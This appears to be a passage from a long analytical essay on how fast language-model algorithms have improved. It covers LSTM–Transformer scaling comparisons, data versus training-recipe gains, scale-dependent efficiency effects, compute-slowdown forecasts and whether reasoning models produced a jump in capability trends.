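A better LSTM would be a more serious problem. The team used a standard single-layer design with settings from a 2017 study, and they checked that two layers did worse. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. This made the baseline stronger, but it also showed how much a single setting could matter. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change its slope. Something similar happened with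 stochastic gradient descent, the older optimiser in the table, which had a reputation for working very badly on Transformers until researchers found settings that made it nearly competitive.

Other studies give mixed evidence on the scaling slope. A 2021 study of speech models found that Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. A 2022 study of translation found little difference between architectures, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid, in how loss fell with data.

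Ho and colleagues used a regression to estimate the Transformer's gain at 7.2x. Neither that estimate nor the 352x comes from training a large LSTM and a large Transformer side by side. They assumed the same proportional drop in loss at every scale, but the small runs suggest that the advantage grows with scale. The experiment is better evidence on this question because the same people trained both networks on the same data. But the runs were small, so the exact size of the gain is still very uncertain.

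The experiments account for 3,360x of the estimated 22,000x, leaving a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. That remainder could come from data selection, better tokenization, or many small innovations that nobody tested. Even if all of it came from small improvements, the Transformer would account for about 59 percent of the 22,000x on a logarithmic scale. But the 22,000x estimate is so uncertain that an experimental total of 500x or 100,000x would also have been consistent with it, so the fairly close match between the two totals is weak support for either.

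### Do gains from data come in steps?

The ablations measured loss on a fixed body of text, which is a poor way to detect the benefit of better training data. A model trained on carefully chosen educational text may answer questions much better without being much better at predicting ordinary web pages. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress has come from data, although he sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

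In a September 2026 experiment, researchers measured the effects of data and algorithms separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of the two, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

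At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one gave a 12.0x gain, or 1.51x a year. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave 3.7x, or 1.24x a year. The recipe figure fits well with the small gains in the ablations. It leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the one architectural change that passed the threshold, because even the oldest recipe used a Transformer.

The gains again did not multiply. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44x, but a direct comparison of the full 2019 combination with the full 2025 one showed a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total. The benchmark scores were nearly additive, with separate data and recipe effects explaining 88 percent of the variation, so the shortfall may come partly from how the calculation converts scores into compute.

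The data gains came unevenly. The Pile, a dataset that mixed 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and court opinions, did much worse on this test than the older OpenWebText. The later datasets made up for that drop, so their gains come to more than the full 12x. The recipes had a setback too. GPT-NeoX scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget, although it was better at smaller ones.

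The drop probably has more to do with the benchmarks than with the data. The benchmarks test knowledge of ordinary English prose, so the Pile's code and legal opinions would have helped little. The figures for the Pile and GPT-NeoX are also extrapolations, and the experimenters expected the Pile to overtake the much smaller OpenWebText in larger runs. With only one dataset a year, the gains would have arrived in steps even if researchers had improved their filters every week.

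A comparison at larger budgets, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, also suggests unevenness. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, but the creators of the DCLM-Baseline dataset claimed a tenfold gain. A gain that large would just qualify as a breakthrough if it came from a single innovation, but the dataset combines many filtering decisions, and the figure is its creators' own.

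Data may also matter less in large models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones can absorb more of it. Aggressive filtering also eventually forces developers to repeat the same material. Many improvements to model recipes matter more in large models, because they prevent training from breaking down at sizes that a 10¹⁹ FLOP experiment does not reach. The threefold advantage of data over recipes could therefore shrink or even reverse at the frontier.

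Some of the largest single gains may lie outside both experiments. Ho's survey cites a rough estimate that individual innovations in post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, are usually worth 5x to 30x. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained roughly 10x on some benchmarks. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 3 percent of the training compute, a gain of more than thirtyfold, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, which matters for catch-up estimates such as Scher's, but it does much less to advance the frontier.

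### What laboratories find

Public experiments can only test published methods. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a rare account of the size of the innovations that companies see internally. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers". Small ones of about 1.2x are frequent, medium ones of about 2x are occasional, and very large ones of about 10x appear "every once in a while". He guesses that the total is now about 4x a year.

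One 10x discovery improves efficiency as much as nearly thirteen 1.2x discoveries multiplied together. Suppose a laboratory makes four 1.2x discoveries and one 2x discovery in a typical year, and their gains multiply fully. Its efficiency rises 4.1-fold, or 41-fold if it also makes a 10x discovery. Steady small discoveries and rare large ones can easily coexist in the same laboratory. Forecasting next year's progress mostly requires knowing how rare the large ones are, which Amodei doesn't say.

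Amodei says DeepSeek-V3, which many people took for a breakthrough because it was so cheap to train, was an expected point on the existing cost curve. He was arguing for export controls on chips at the time and had an interest in downplaying the model, but his reasoning is easy to follow. Costs had been falling about 4x a year, and DeepSeek-V3 was somewhat weaker than American models that were about a year old, so a much lower training cost was on trend. He treats "shifting the paradigm", a change in what developers scale up, separately from these multipliers, so his 4x a year excludes the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

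Byrnes, who researches AI safety and readily admits that he has never trained a language model, doubts that core algorithms have improved anywhere near this fast. He divides progress in language models into five categories:

- The core learning algorithm, including architecture and optimisers.
- Methods that let models handle long texts.
- Engineering for particular chips and training set-ups.
- Better data, including distillation.
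- Changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, such as training models to reason or to use tools.

In the first category he counts the Transformer, the Chinchilla correction, and perhaps another 10x from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30 percent a year. His 10x estimate combines 2x or 3x for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5x for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and about 2x for improvements they missed. The third category takes endless work, but its gains are limited because a chip can't be more than fully used.

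That ceiling is the basis of his complaint about Amodei's figure. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 percent of their theoretical speed, buys more of them, and finds that communication delays reduce this to 40 percent. Its engineers get back to 60 percent, and the company counts this as a 1.5x algorithmic gain. An outsider would see only a larger cluster running as efficiently as before. Multiplying the 1.5x by the growth in compute counts the same improvement twice. One commenter supported this with figures showing that large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used 30 to 55 percent of their chips' capacity, with no strong upward trend.

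Byrnes tested his account against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source language model. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from core algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from data. The hardware figure has a source, but the others are guesses he chose to fit the total, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible.

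Several readers thought Byrnes had underrated algorithms. One pointed out that Amodei had guessed 4x for the present and never claimed that rate for the past. Byrnes reworded the passage but still reads Amodei as implying at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, since three 10x discoveries alone would give a 1,000-fold gain. Another reader argued that reinforcement learning belongs with the efficiency gains, because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it. This is a fair objection to Byrnes's categories, and accepting it would move some of the largest recent gains back into the software term.

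The longest reply listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter estimated gives a gain of about 2x on its own. A co-author of the study answered that these techniques fell outside its scope, which ended in mid-2023. After the comments, Byrnes raised his estimate of the gain since the Transformer and Chinchilla from 3x to 5x up to 10x. His estimate could easily change again, since it doubled or tripled in response to a list of omissions, but it would have to rise another 300-fold to reach 3,000x.

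The same commenter pointed to a possible 10x gain. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, even though it followed Kaplan's mistaken advice about model size. The commenter found no algorithm in DeepMind's paper that would explain this. Byrnes suspected the training data, which had about twenty times as much text from books, but conceded that unpublished methods or better settings could also be responsible. Someone fitting a curve to published models may be unable to tell whether such a gain came from private data or a secret algorithm.

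## How one breakthrough can look like years of steady progress

An innovation can look like steady progress for years after everyone has adopted it, if its advantage grows with the size of training runs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines a world that switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then builds larger Transformers until 2025 without changing the algorithms. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. Anyone who keeps comparing new models with LSTMs will find a tenfold efficiency improvement over those seven years, or about 39 percent a year.

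### Deriving the growing gain

Write the part of the loss that scale can remove as aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one, with β greater than α, so that the new method's curve is steeper. (These exponents apply to compute, unlike the α and β in Hoffmann's formula.) If the old method uses C FLOP and the new one needs C′ FLOP to reach the same loss, then

aC^(−α) = bC′^(−β)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

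and the compute-equivalent gain is

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The factor (a/b)^(1/β) is constant, while the other factor grows with the budget because α/β is less than 1. If budgets grow by a factor of G each year, the gain grows exponentially, by a factor of G^(1 − α/β) per year.

Suppose α/β = 0.65 and compute grows 4.1x a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. The gain then grows by 4.1^0.35, or 1.64x a year. On a logarithmic plot this is a straight line, just as it would be if a laboratory found a new 1.64x improvement every year. But if compute grows only 1.5x a year, the gain grows 1.15x a year, and if compute stops growing, the gain stops growing too.

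In this formula C is the old method's compute, so f(C) shows how cheaply a Transformer could match an LSTM trained on a frontier budget. Nobody trains such LSTMs. Laboratories spend their frontier budgets on Transformers, and the more natural question is how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match them. Solving the same equation for C gives the gain in terms of the new method's compute, the form that appeared earlier in the LSTM comparison:

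g(C′) = (a/b)^(1/α) × C′^(β/α − 1)

The exponent is now 0.54 instead of 0.35, so the gain grows faster.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in gain, by old method's compute | Yearly growth in gain, by new method's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1x | 1.64x | 2.14x |
| 1.5x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| none | none | none |

The choice matters even more for the total gain. If the two curves cross at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain is about 126x when the old method uses 10²² FLOP and about 1,700x when the new method does. Both numbers are correct, but they compare the methods at different losses. The larger one is for a loss that the old method could reach only with 1,700 times the frontier compute budget.

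One breakthrough can also look like steady progress without changing the scaling exponent. The gain from the Chinchilla correction roughly doubles between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. With compute growing 4.1x a year, the gain grows about 1.6x a year, all from one finding published in 2022.

### Progress relative to what?

When an algorithm's gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. But it is always about twice as efficient as ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use the whole network for every word, so its rate of improvement relative to them is zero.

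The 63 percent is approximate. The exponents in the latest version of the study give 48 percent when measured by the LSTM's compute and 73 percent when measured by the Transformer's. The zero is less certain, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models have the same twofold advantage at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two scaling studies that found the advantage is larger and grows with compute. One estimates 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰. They disagree about the size, but if either is right, the series also improves against dense Transformers.

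The choice of reference doesn't change how good the models are. With LSTMs as the reference, some of the improvement counts as algorithmic progress, while with dense Transformers the same improvement counts as the effect of more compute on a steeper curve. Both descriptions give the same forecast if compute keeps growing at its old rate, but different forecasts if that rate changes.

Forethought tries to separate the two by estimating how much efficiency would have risen at a fixed compute budget. It uses the first version of the Gundlach study, which had larger totals. With developers' actual compute budgets, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even the slower rate is a poor guide to how often new ideas arrive, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came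 from the switch to the Transformer.

### Do the published rates contain this effect?

This may explain less of the measured progress than it seems to. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the data behind Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate include models with many different compute budgets in the same year, so if later models were no better than earlier ones with equal compute, the regression should find no progress. The commenter added that date and compute are strongly correlated in the data, which makes the results very noisy.

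The commenter is right about a dataset that contains only Transformers. In a mixed dataset, though, a statistical model that gives LSTMs and Transformers the same slope, γ, will be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose that after the switch, compute grew by exactly G every year with no new ideas. If the Transformers' true slope, β, is steeper than γ, their loss falls faster than the model predicts. Only the date variable can account for the difference, so the analyst reports yearly progress of G^(β/γ − 1). If γ equals β, this is 1, meaning no progress. If γ equals the LSTMs' slope, it is 2.14x in the illustration, and if γ is halfway between the two slopes, it is 1.35x. Real budgets vary within each year, which should reduce the error but not remove it.

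Plotting the compute needed to reach a fixed score over time is less likely to make one breakthrough look like steady progress. Once a Transformer has reached that score, an identical Transformer trained a year later needs just as much compute, so the switch from LSTMs to Transformers would appear as a single drop. LSTMs had left the frontier long before the period Scher studied, so the Transformer's growing lead over them can't explain the high rates he found, which would have to come from better data or other innovations.

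### What happens when compute growth slows

With a scale-dependent innovation, slower compute growth also slows measured efficiency growth. Composite models usually multiply compute by software efficiency as if the two were independent, which gives the wrong answer in this case. In the illustration, physical compute grows 4.1x a year and measured efficiency 2.14x, so effective compute grows about 8.8x. If compute growth drops to 1.5x, efficiency growth drops to 1.24x, and effective compute grows only about 23-fold over five years. A forecaster who left efficiency growth at 2.14x would expect effective compute to grow 3.2x a year, or about 340-fold over the same period.

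A slowdown is plausible because larger investments take longer to turn into working chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that a laboratory can rent up to $30 million of computing power almost immediately, while a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build and the largest data centres take two to three. A new cutting-edge chip factory, at around $300 billion of investment, takes four to five years.

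Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that researchers improve software efficiency by running experiments, which also take compute. Like the AI Futures Project, they allow for ideas getting harder to find. After a period of adjustment, software efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute, and

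horizon growth = ε × (training compute growth + r × experimental compute growth)

All growth rates here are logarithmic. The constant r is the growth in efficiency per unit of growth in experimental compute, and ε, estimated at about 0.45, is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1 percent rise in effective compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, horizon growth is proportional to that rate, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

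The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which compute grows at roughly its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows. This slowdown delays the date when AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. These dates are based on the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, so a faster trend would bring them forward.

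To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The theory predicts that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation left after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, and 95 percent once they corrected for how the developers had divided compute between parameters and data. The line flattens somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, delays get longer, and the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

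They don't regard this test as decisive, and it doesn't check the central assumption. Compute and the horizon both grew steadily from 2018 to 2025, so the historical record can't show what would happen to the horizon if compute growth slowed. Their result also depends on experimental compute being the bottleneck in research. When they add human researchers to the model and let staff numbers keep growing, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is more optimistic. It predicts that compute limits will slow the horizon's growth somewhat, but that developers will partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms.

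Slower compute growth can slow algorithmic progress even if the gains from innovations don't depend on scale. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every compute budget, and progress slows because researchers can run fewer experiments. If an existing algorithm also has a steeper scaling curve, its advantage over older ones increases with compute, so slower compute growth also slows that increase. If both effects are real, the model understates the slowdown.

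### A breakthrough that looks minor in small tests

Scale dependence also affects which innovations researchers notice. At small compute budgets, a badly chosen learning rate could easily hide a gain like the one from the Chinchilla correction. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might even do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. If so, limits on compute would delay the discovery of new algorithms as well as reduce the benefit from known ones.

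Small tests can also make an innovation look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports an example from looped Transformers, which run text through the same middle layers more than once. When the experimenters enlarged only those middle layers, the compute multiplier fell below 1 at the largest budgets, so the change had become harmful. Data filtering may follow the same pattern. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

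The timing of breakthroughs may therefore depend on compute. Forethought describes a pool of possible algorithmic improvements that grows as compute budgets rise, because each new range of budgets makes more improvements worth finding. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would then beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. On this view, if a government capped the size of training runs, algorithmic progress would weaken the cap more slowly than the usual estimates imply. Trying to hold back algorithms while compute kept growing would probably fail.

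The same account makes extrapolation less reliable in both directions. Progress at a fixed budget was slower than the headline rates, which is a reason to expect less of it in future. But if larger budgets make new kinds of improvement possible, we can't tell much about how many will be found at the next budgets from the number found at past ones.

### Evidence that slopes rarely change

All of this depends on the new method having a steeper curve, and several experiments have found equal slopes. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) compared two rather different designs on language modelling, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks. As the training data grew, the loss of both fell with an exponent of about 0.066, and the two exponents matched to within roughly 1 percent.

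Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test on machine translation in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*. They trained an ordinary translation Transformer, a GPT-style Transformer and a hybrid with a Transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder, each with about 300 million parameters, on up to 512 million sentence pairs. The same exponent fitted all three, and when exponents are equal, a weaker architecture needs more data by the same factor at every target loss. Their exponent was about a quarter, so an architecture with a coefficient 10 percent worse needs about 1.46 times as much data.

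These results are good evidence that ordinary design changes don't change the curve's slope, and the Gundlach team found much the same for the components introduced after 2017. But these results are weaker evidence about the Transformer, because the 2017 comparison involved only recurrent networks and the hybrid kept half of the Transformer. Both studies also varied data instead of total compute. Bansal and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the finding extends to very different architectures.

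Liu and Gore (2026) also give a theoretical argument for equal slopes. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, they propose that the exponents are fixed by basic features of today's language models, such as softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. In their theory, loss falls with the one-sixth power of compute when developers choose the best size and shape of model, and changes to architecture or data affect only the coefficient. Large breakthroughs would still be possible, since cutting the coefficient by 10 percent is equivalent to having 1.9 times as much compute, and halving it is equivalent to having 64 times as much. But the gain would be the same at every compute budget, so it would appear as a jump in level, and researchers could see it in small tests.

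Liu and Gore say their hypothesis needs more verification. They checked it against three families of models, all Transformers, and say other kinds of system could have different exponents. Still, the hypothesis raises a doubt about the LSTM comparison. The Gundlach team measured a Transformer exponent of 0.093, well below one-sixth (0.167), whereas Hoffmann's much larger models gave 0.154. The team attributes the difference from Hoffmann to differences in data and tokenizer. Another possibility is that slopes measured on tiny models haven't settled yet, in which case the gap between LSTMs and Transformers could narrow or widen at larger sizes.

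Theorists also disagree about data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) ties the exponent for data to the share of rare patterns in the training text, and so predicts that careful pruning would make the curve steeper. The translation experiments partly contradict this, since filtering barely changed the exponent, but training on machine-translated text made it significantly worse.

Scale dependence alone does not easily explain recent progress. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If progress came only from old algorithms extending their lead at larger budgets, it should have nearly stopped. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation, though better data could itself have changed the slope of the scaling curve. His observation fits more easily with the work of Whitfill and colleagues,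 because their measure of compute includes experiments, which a laboratory can keep expanding while its largest training runs stay the same size.

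## Reasoning models as a test of jump against trend

Reasoning models are the best recent test of whether progress comes in jumps. Researchers were already scoring new models regularly when OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, so this change is much better documented than the switch to the Transformer.

### What changed in late 2024

Earlier language models could work through a problem step by step if a user asked them to, but developers had only recently begun training models to do this well. For o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method works best on tasks a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that have to pass tests. The trained model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers,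 and longer chains tend to give better answers. Developers could now improve a model without a bigger pre-training run, by doing more reinforcement learning or using more computation on each question.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had already tried to measure innovations of this general kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five types of post-training technique: tool use, prompting methods, data generation, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps) and solution selection (generating several answers and choosing one). They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most techniques gave a gain of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1 percent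 as much as the original training. But they ran no experiments of their own, and different techniques helped with different tasks, so a twentyfold gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of general capability.

Ho and Berg did a similar calculation for reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT series, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates from other benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude models centred on around 10x, within a range of 1x to 100x. The gain therefore just reaches the tenfold threshold used earlier to classify single innovations as breakthroughs, but only on some benchmarks. For one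 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was four times as large on a maths competition as on GPQA Diamond.

The estimate depends on identifying pairs of models that differ only in reasoning training, and companies rarely disclose this. It also leaves out other algorithmic improvements made in the meantime. Ho and Berg think this omission could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

A bigger problem is that a compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, so it leaves out the extra compute used to generate longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as much text with extended reasoning turned on. By Ho and Berg's rough estimate, the extra training and the extra computation per answer contribute about equally, so a 10x gain would be about 3x from each. A composite model that puts the full 10x into software efficiency would attribute to algorithms a gain that partly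 comes from using more compute on every answer.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, and finds that the price of reaching a given score falls 5x to 10x a year. At that rate, a fifteenfold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in 14 to 20 months. The extra inference cost is therefore a good reason to discount the size of the initial jump, but a weaker reason to discount later progress.

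### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the change shows up in the overall trend. It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. It fits eight curves to each measure's scores over time.

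| Curve | Form | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two unconnected lines | Reasoning models have their own level and slope |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break | The data determine whether and when the trend changes |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
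| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration set by the exponent p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth in proportion to the level already gained |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite at a finite date |

A curve with more parameters will usually fit past data better, so the researchers compared the curves by how well each one predicted later models that weren't used to fit it. They first fitted each curve to models released up to a cutoff, June 2024 for the capabilities index, and measured its errors over the next six months. Then they added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. They chose the six-month horizon in advance, and their main conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data.

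The reasoning split performed best on the capabilities index, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their line was roughly two to three times as steep. The three measures aren't fully independent, because they score many of the same models and all lean towards maths and programming. The split also benefits from hindsight, since someone has to decide which models count as reasoning models, and nobody could have fitted the second line in August 2024.

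A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, showing no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the test could easily have missed a break, because there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

WeirdML scores also rise slowly as general capability increases. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model that goes from 145 to 150 on the capabilities index should improve from 49 to 59 percent on WeirdML, but from 48 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles. A modest jump would therefore be harder to see on WeirdML, so its straight trend line is only weak evidence that progress there didn't speed up.

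### Why a jump and a curve look alike

On each of the three measures that accelerated, several smooth curves did nearly as well as the split. To see which were close, the researchers removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions, and checked whether the ranking changed. Small removals are often enough to change it, because a smooth curve can follow a broken line closely.

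A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, shows how closely a smooth curve can match a jump. Its line for record-setting non-reasoning models rises about 6 points a year, and its line for reasoning models rises 14. On 12 September 2024, the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. A single quadratic curve fitted by least squares to the non-reasoning line before that date and the reasoning line after it stays within 2 points of them, except in roughly the last four months before the break, when the gap reaches 3.7 points. For comparison, the 90 percent interval for GPT-4's score alone is more than 9 points wide.

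The two also give similar forecasts at first. For 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the broken line predicts about 165 and the quadratic about 168.5. Epoch AI gave Astra a score of 167, almost exactly in between. By June 2027 the predictions are 176 and 185, so the curves that are hardest to tell apart in past data differ most at the dates forecasters care about.

A model that can't represent a jump may also get the date of the change wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected lines to data through December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year at a bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The 90 percent interval for the bend's date ended in August 2024, which seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause.

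But the two lines had to meet, so the fit could represent a jump only by bending earlier. In the newer data, where the two trend lines are not connected, extending the reasoning line backwards makes them cross in early February 2024. A fit with connected lines could therefore place the change months too early, even if nothing happened until September. The same analysis compared the bend only with a single straight line. It left the comparison with smooth exponential growth for later work, and the eight-curve study made that comparison.

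### What has happened since

The faster growth has lasted. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the capabilities index rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, close to the fitted reasoning line's 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index in November 2026. Epoch had switched the index to a new statistical method earlier that month, so comparisons with older scores need care.

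Most of the gain came from the steeper slope. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above the old line's projected level, and the initial jump accounts for only 4.7 of those points. A forecast of a single jump in September 2024, followed by a return to the old rate, would have missed about three quarters of the difference.

### A breakthrough, a new input or targeted training?

If training models to reason was an ordinary breakthrough, such as a one-time 10x gain, its discovery explains the jump but not why progress stayed fast afterward. For the trend to steepen as well, the method would have to keep producing gains as developers put more resources into it.

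Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that developers could increase compute for reinforcement learning much faster than total training compute because reinforcement learning had used so little. From o1 to o3, released in April 2025, the compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold. At that pace it would match the largest training runs within perhaps a year, and then it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4x a year. Progress might slow at that point.

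On this account, the steep slope is temporary, and a forecaster who extends it for several years will be too optimistic. The capabilities index showed no slowdown up to September 2026. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but the rest of the account could still be right, because companies don't publish how they divide their compute and reasoning training may have had more room to grow than expected.

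The acceleration could also be narrower than it appears on a general index. Companies trained their models on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and the acceleration appeared on measures that test much the same skills. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge counts reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as one of the few real algorithmic advances of recent years, but calls it "vitally dependent" on its datasets. If he is right, much of the apparent jump in algorithms came from people writing problems and tests.

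The benchmark evidence partly contradicts this. Among benchmarks with scores for both a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart, Ho and Berg found that only about 10 percent showed essentially no improvement, and most of the rest improved by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, but they did little better than other models at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg point out that most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so a collection of them will tend to make the benefit look more general than it is.

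In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two at the top of the index. This is a reason not to treat the index as a measure of all useful work, but a single test can't show whether progress on such work had sped up.

These explanations overlap, and timing can't distinguish them because, within a few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning, let models use more computation per answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Most plausibly, a real discovery opened up a new use for compute, and the benefits were largest in the subjects companies chose to train on. The discovery adequately explains the jump, but how long the trend after it lasts depends on the supply of compute and checkable tasks.

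### Has growth already begun to level off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data are just as compatible with progress that soon levels off. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, before the data ended.

They also built a model in which a system's time horizon is the product of its basic ability and a reasoning boost, each following its own sigmoid. In this version, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning boost would pass its own in June 2026. The forecasts stay close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then flatten.

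The idea behind the model is more persuasive than the fit. Ge and colleagues prove that if the effects of several technologies multiply, and each technology takes off as the previous one levels off, their product can keep growing exponentially until the last one is exhausted. A smooth exponential could therefore be a series of breakthroughs, and extrapolating it assumes that another will arrive in time. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a similar series of S-curves, but to counts of AI systems and papers, which are poor proxies for capability.

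The fit has serious weaknesses. The simple sigmoid has a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues judged both on the data they used to fit the sigmoid. They also measured errors in minutes, while METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds, so any curve close to zero in 2019 fits it almost perfectly, and the last few models largely determine the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and present levelling off as a possibility, not a firm forecast.

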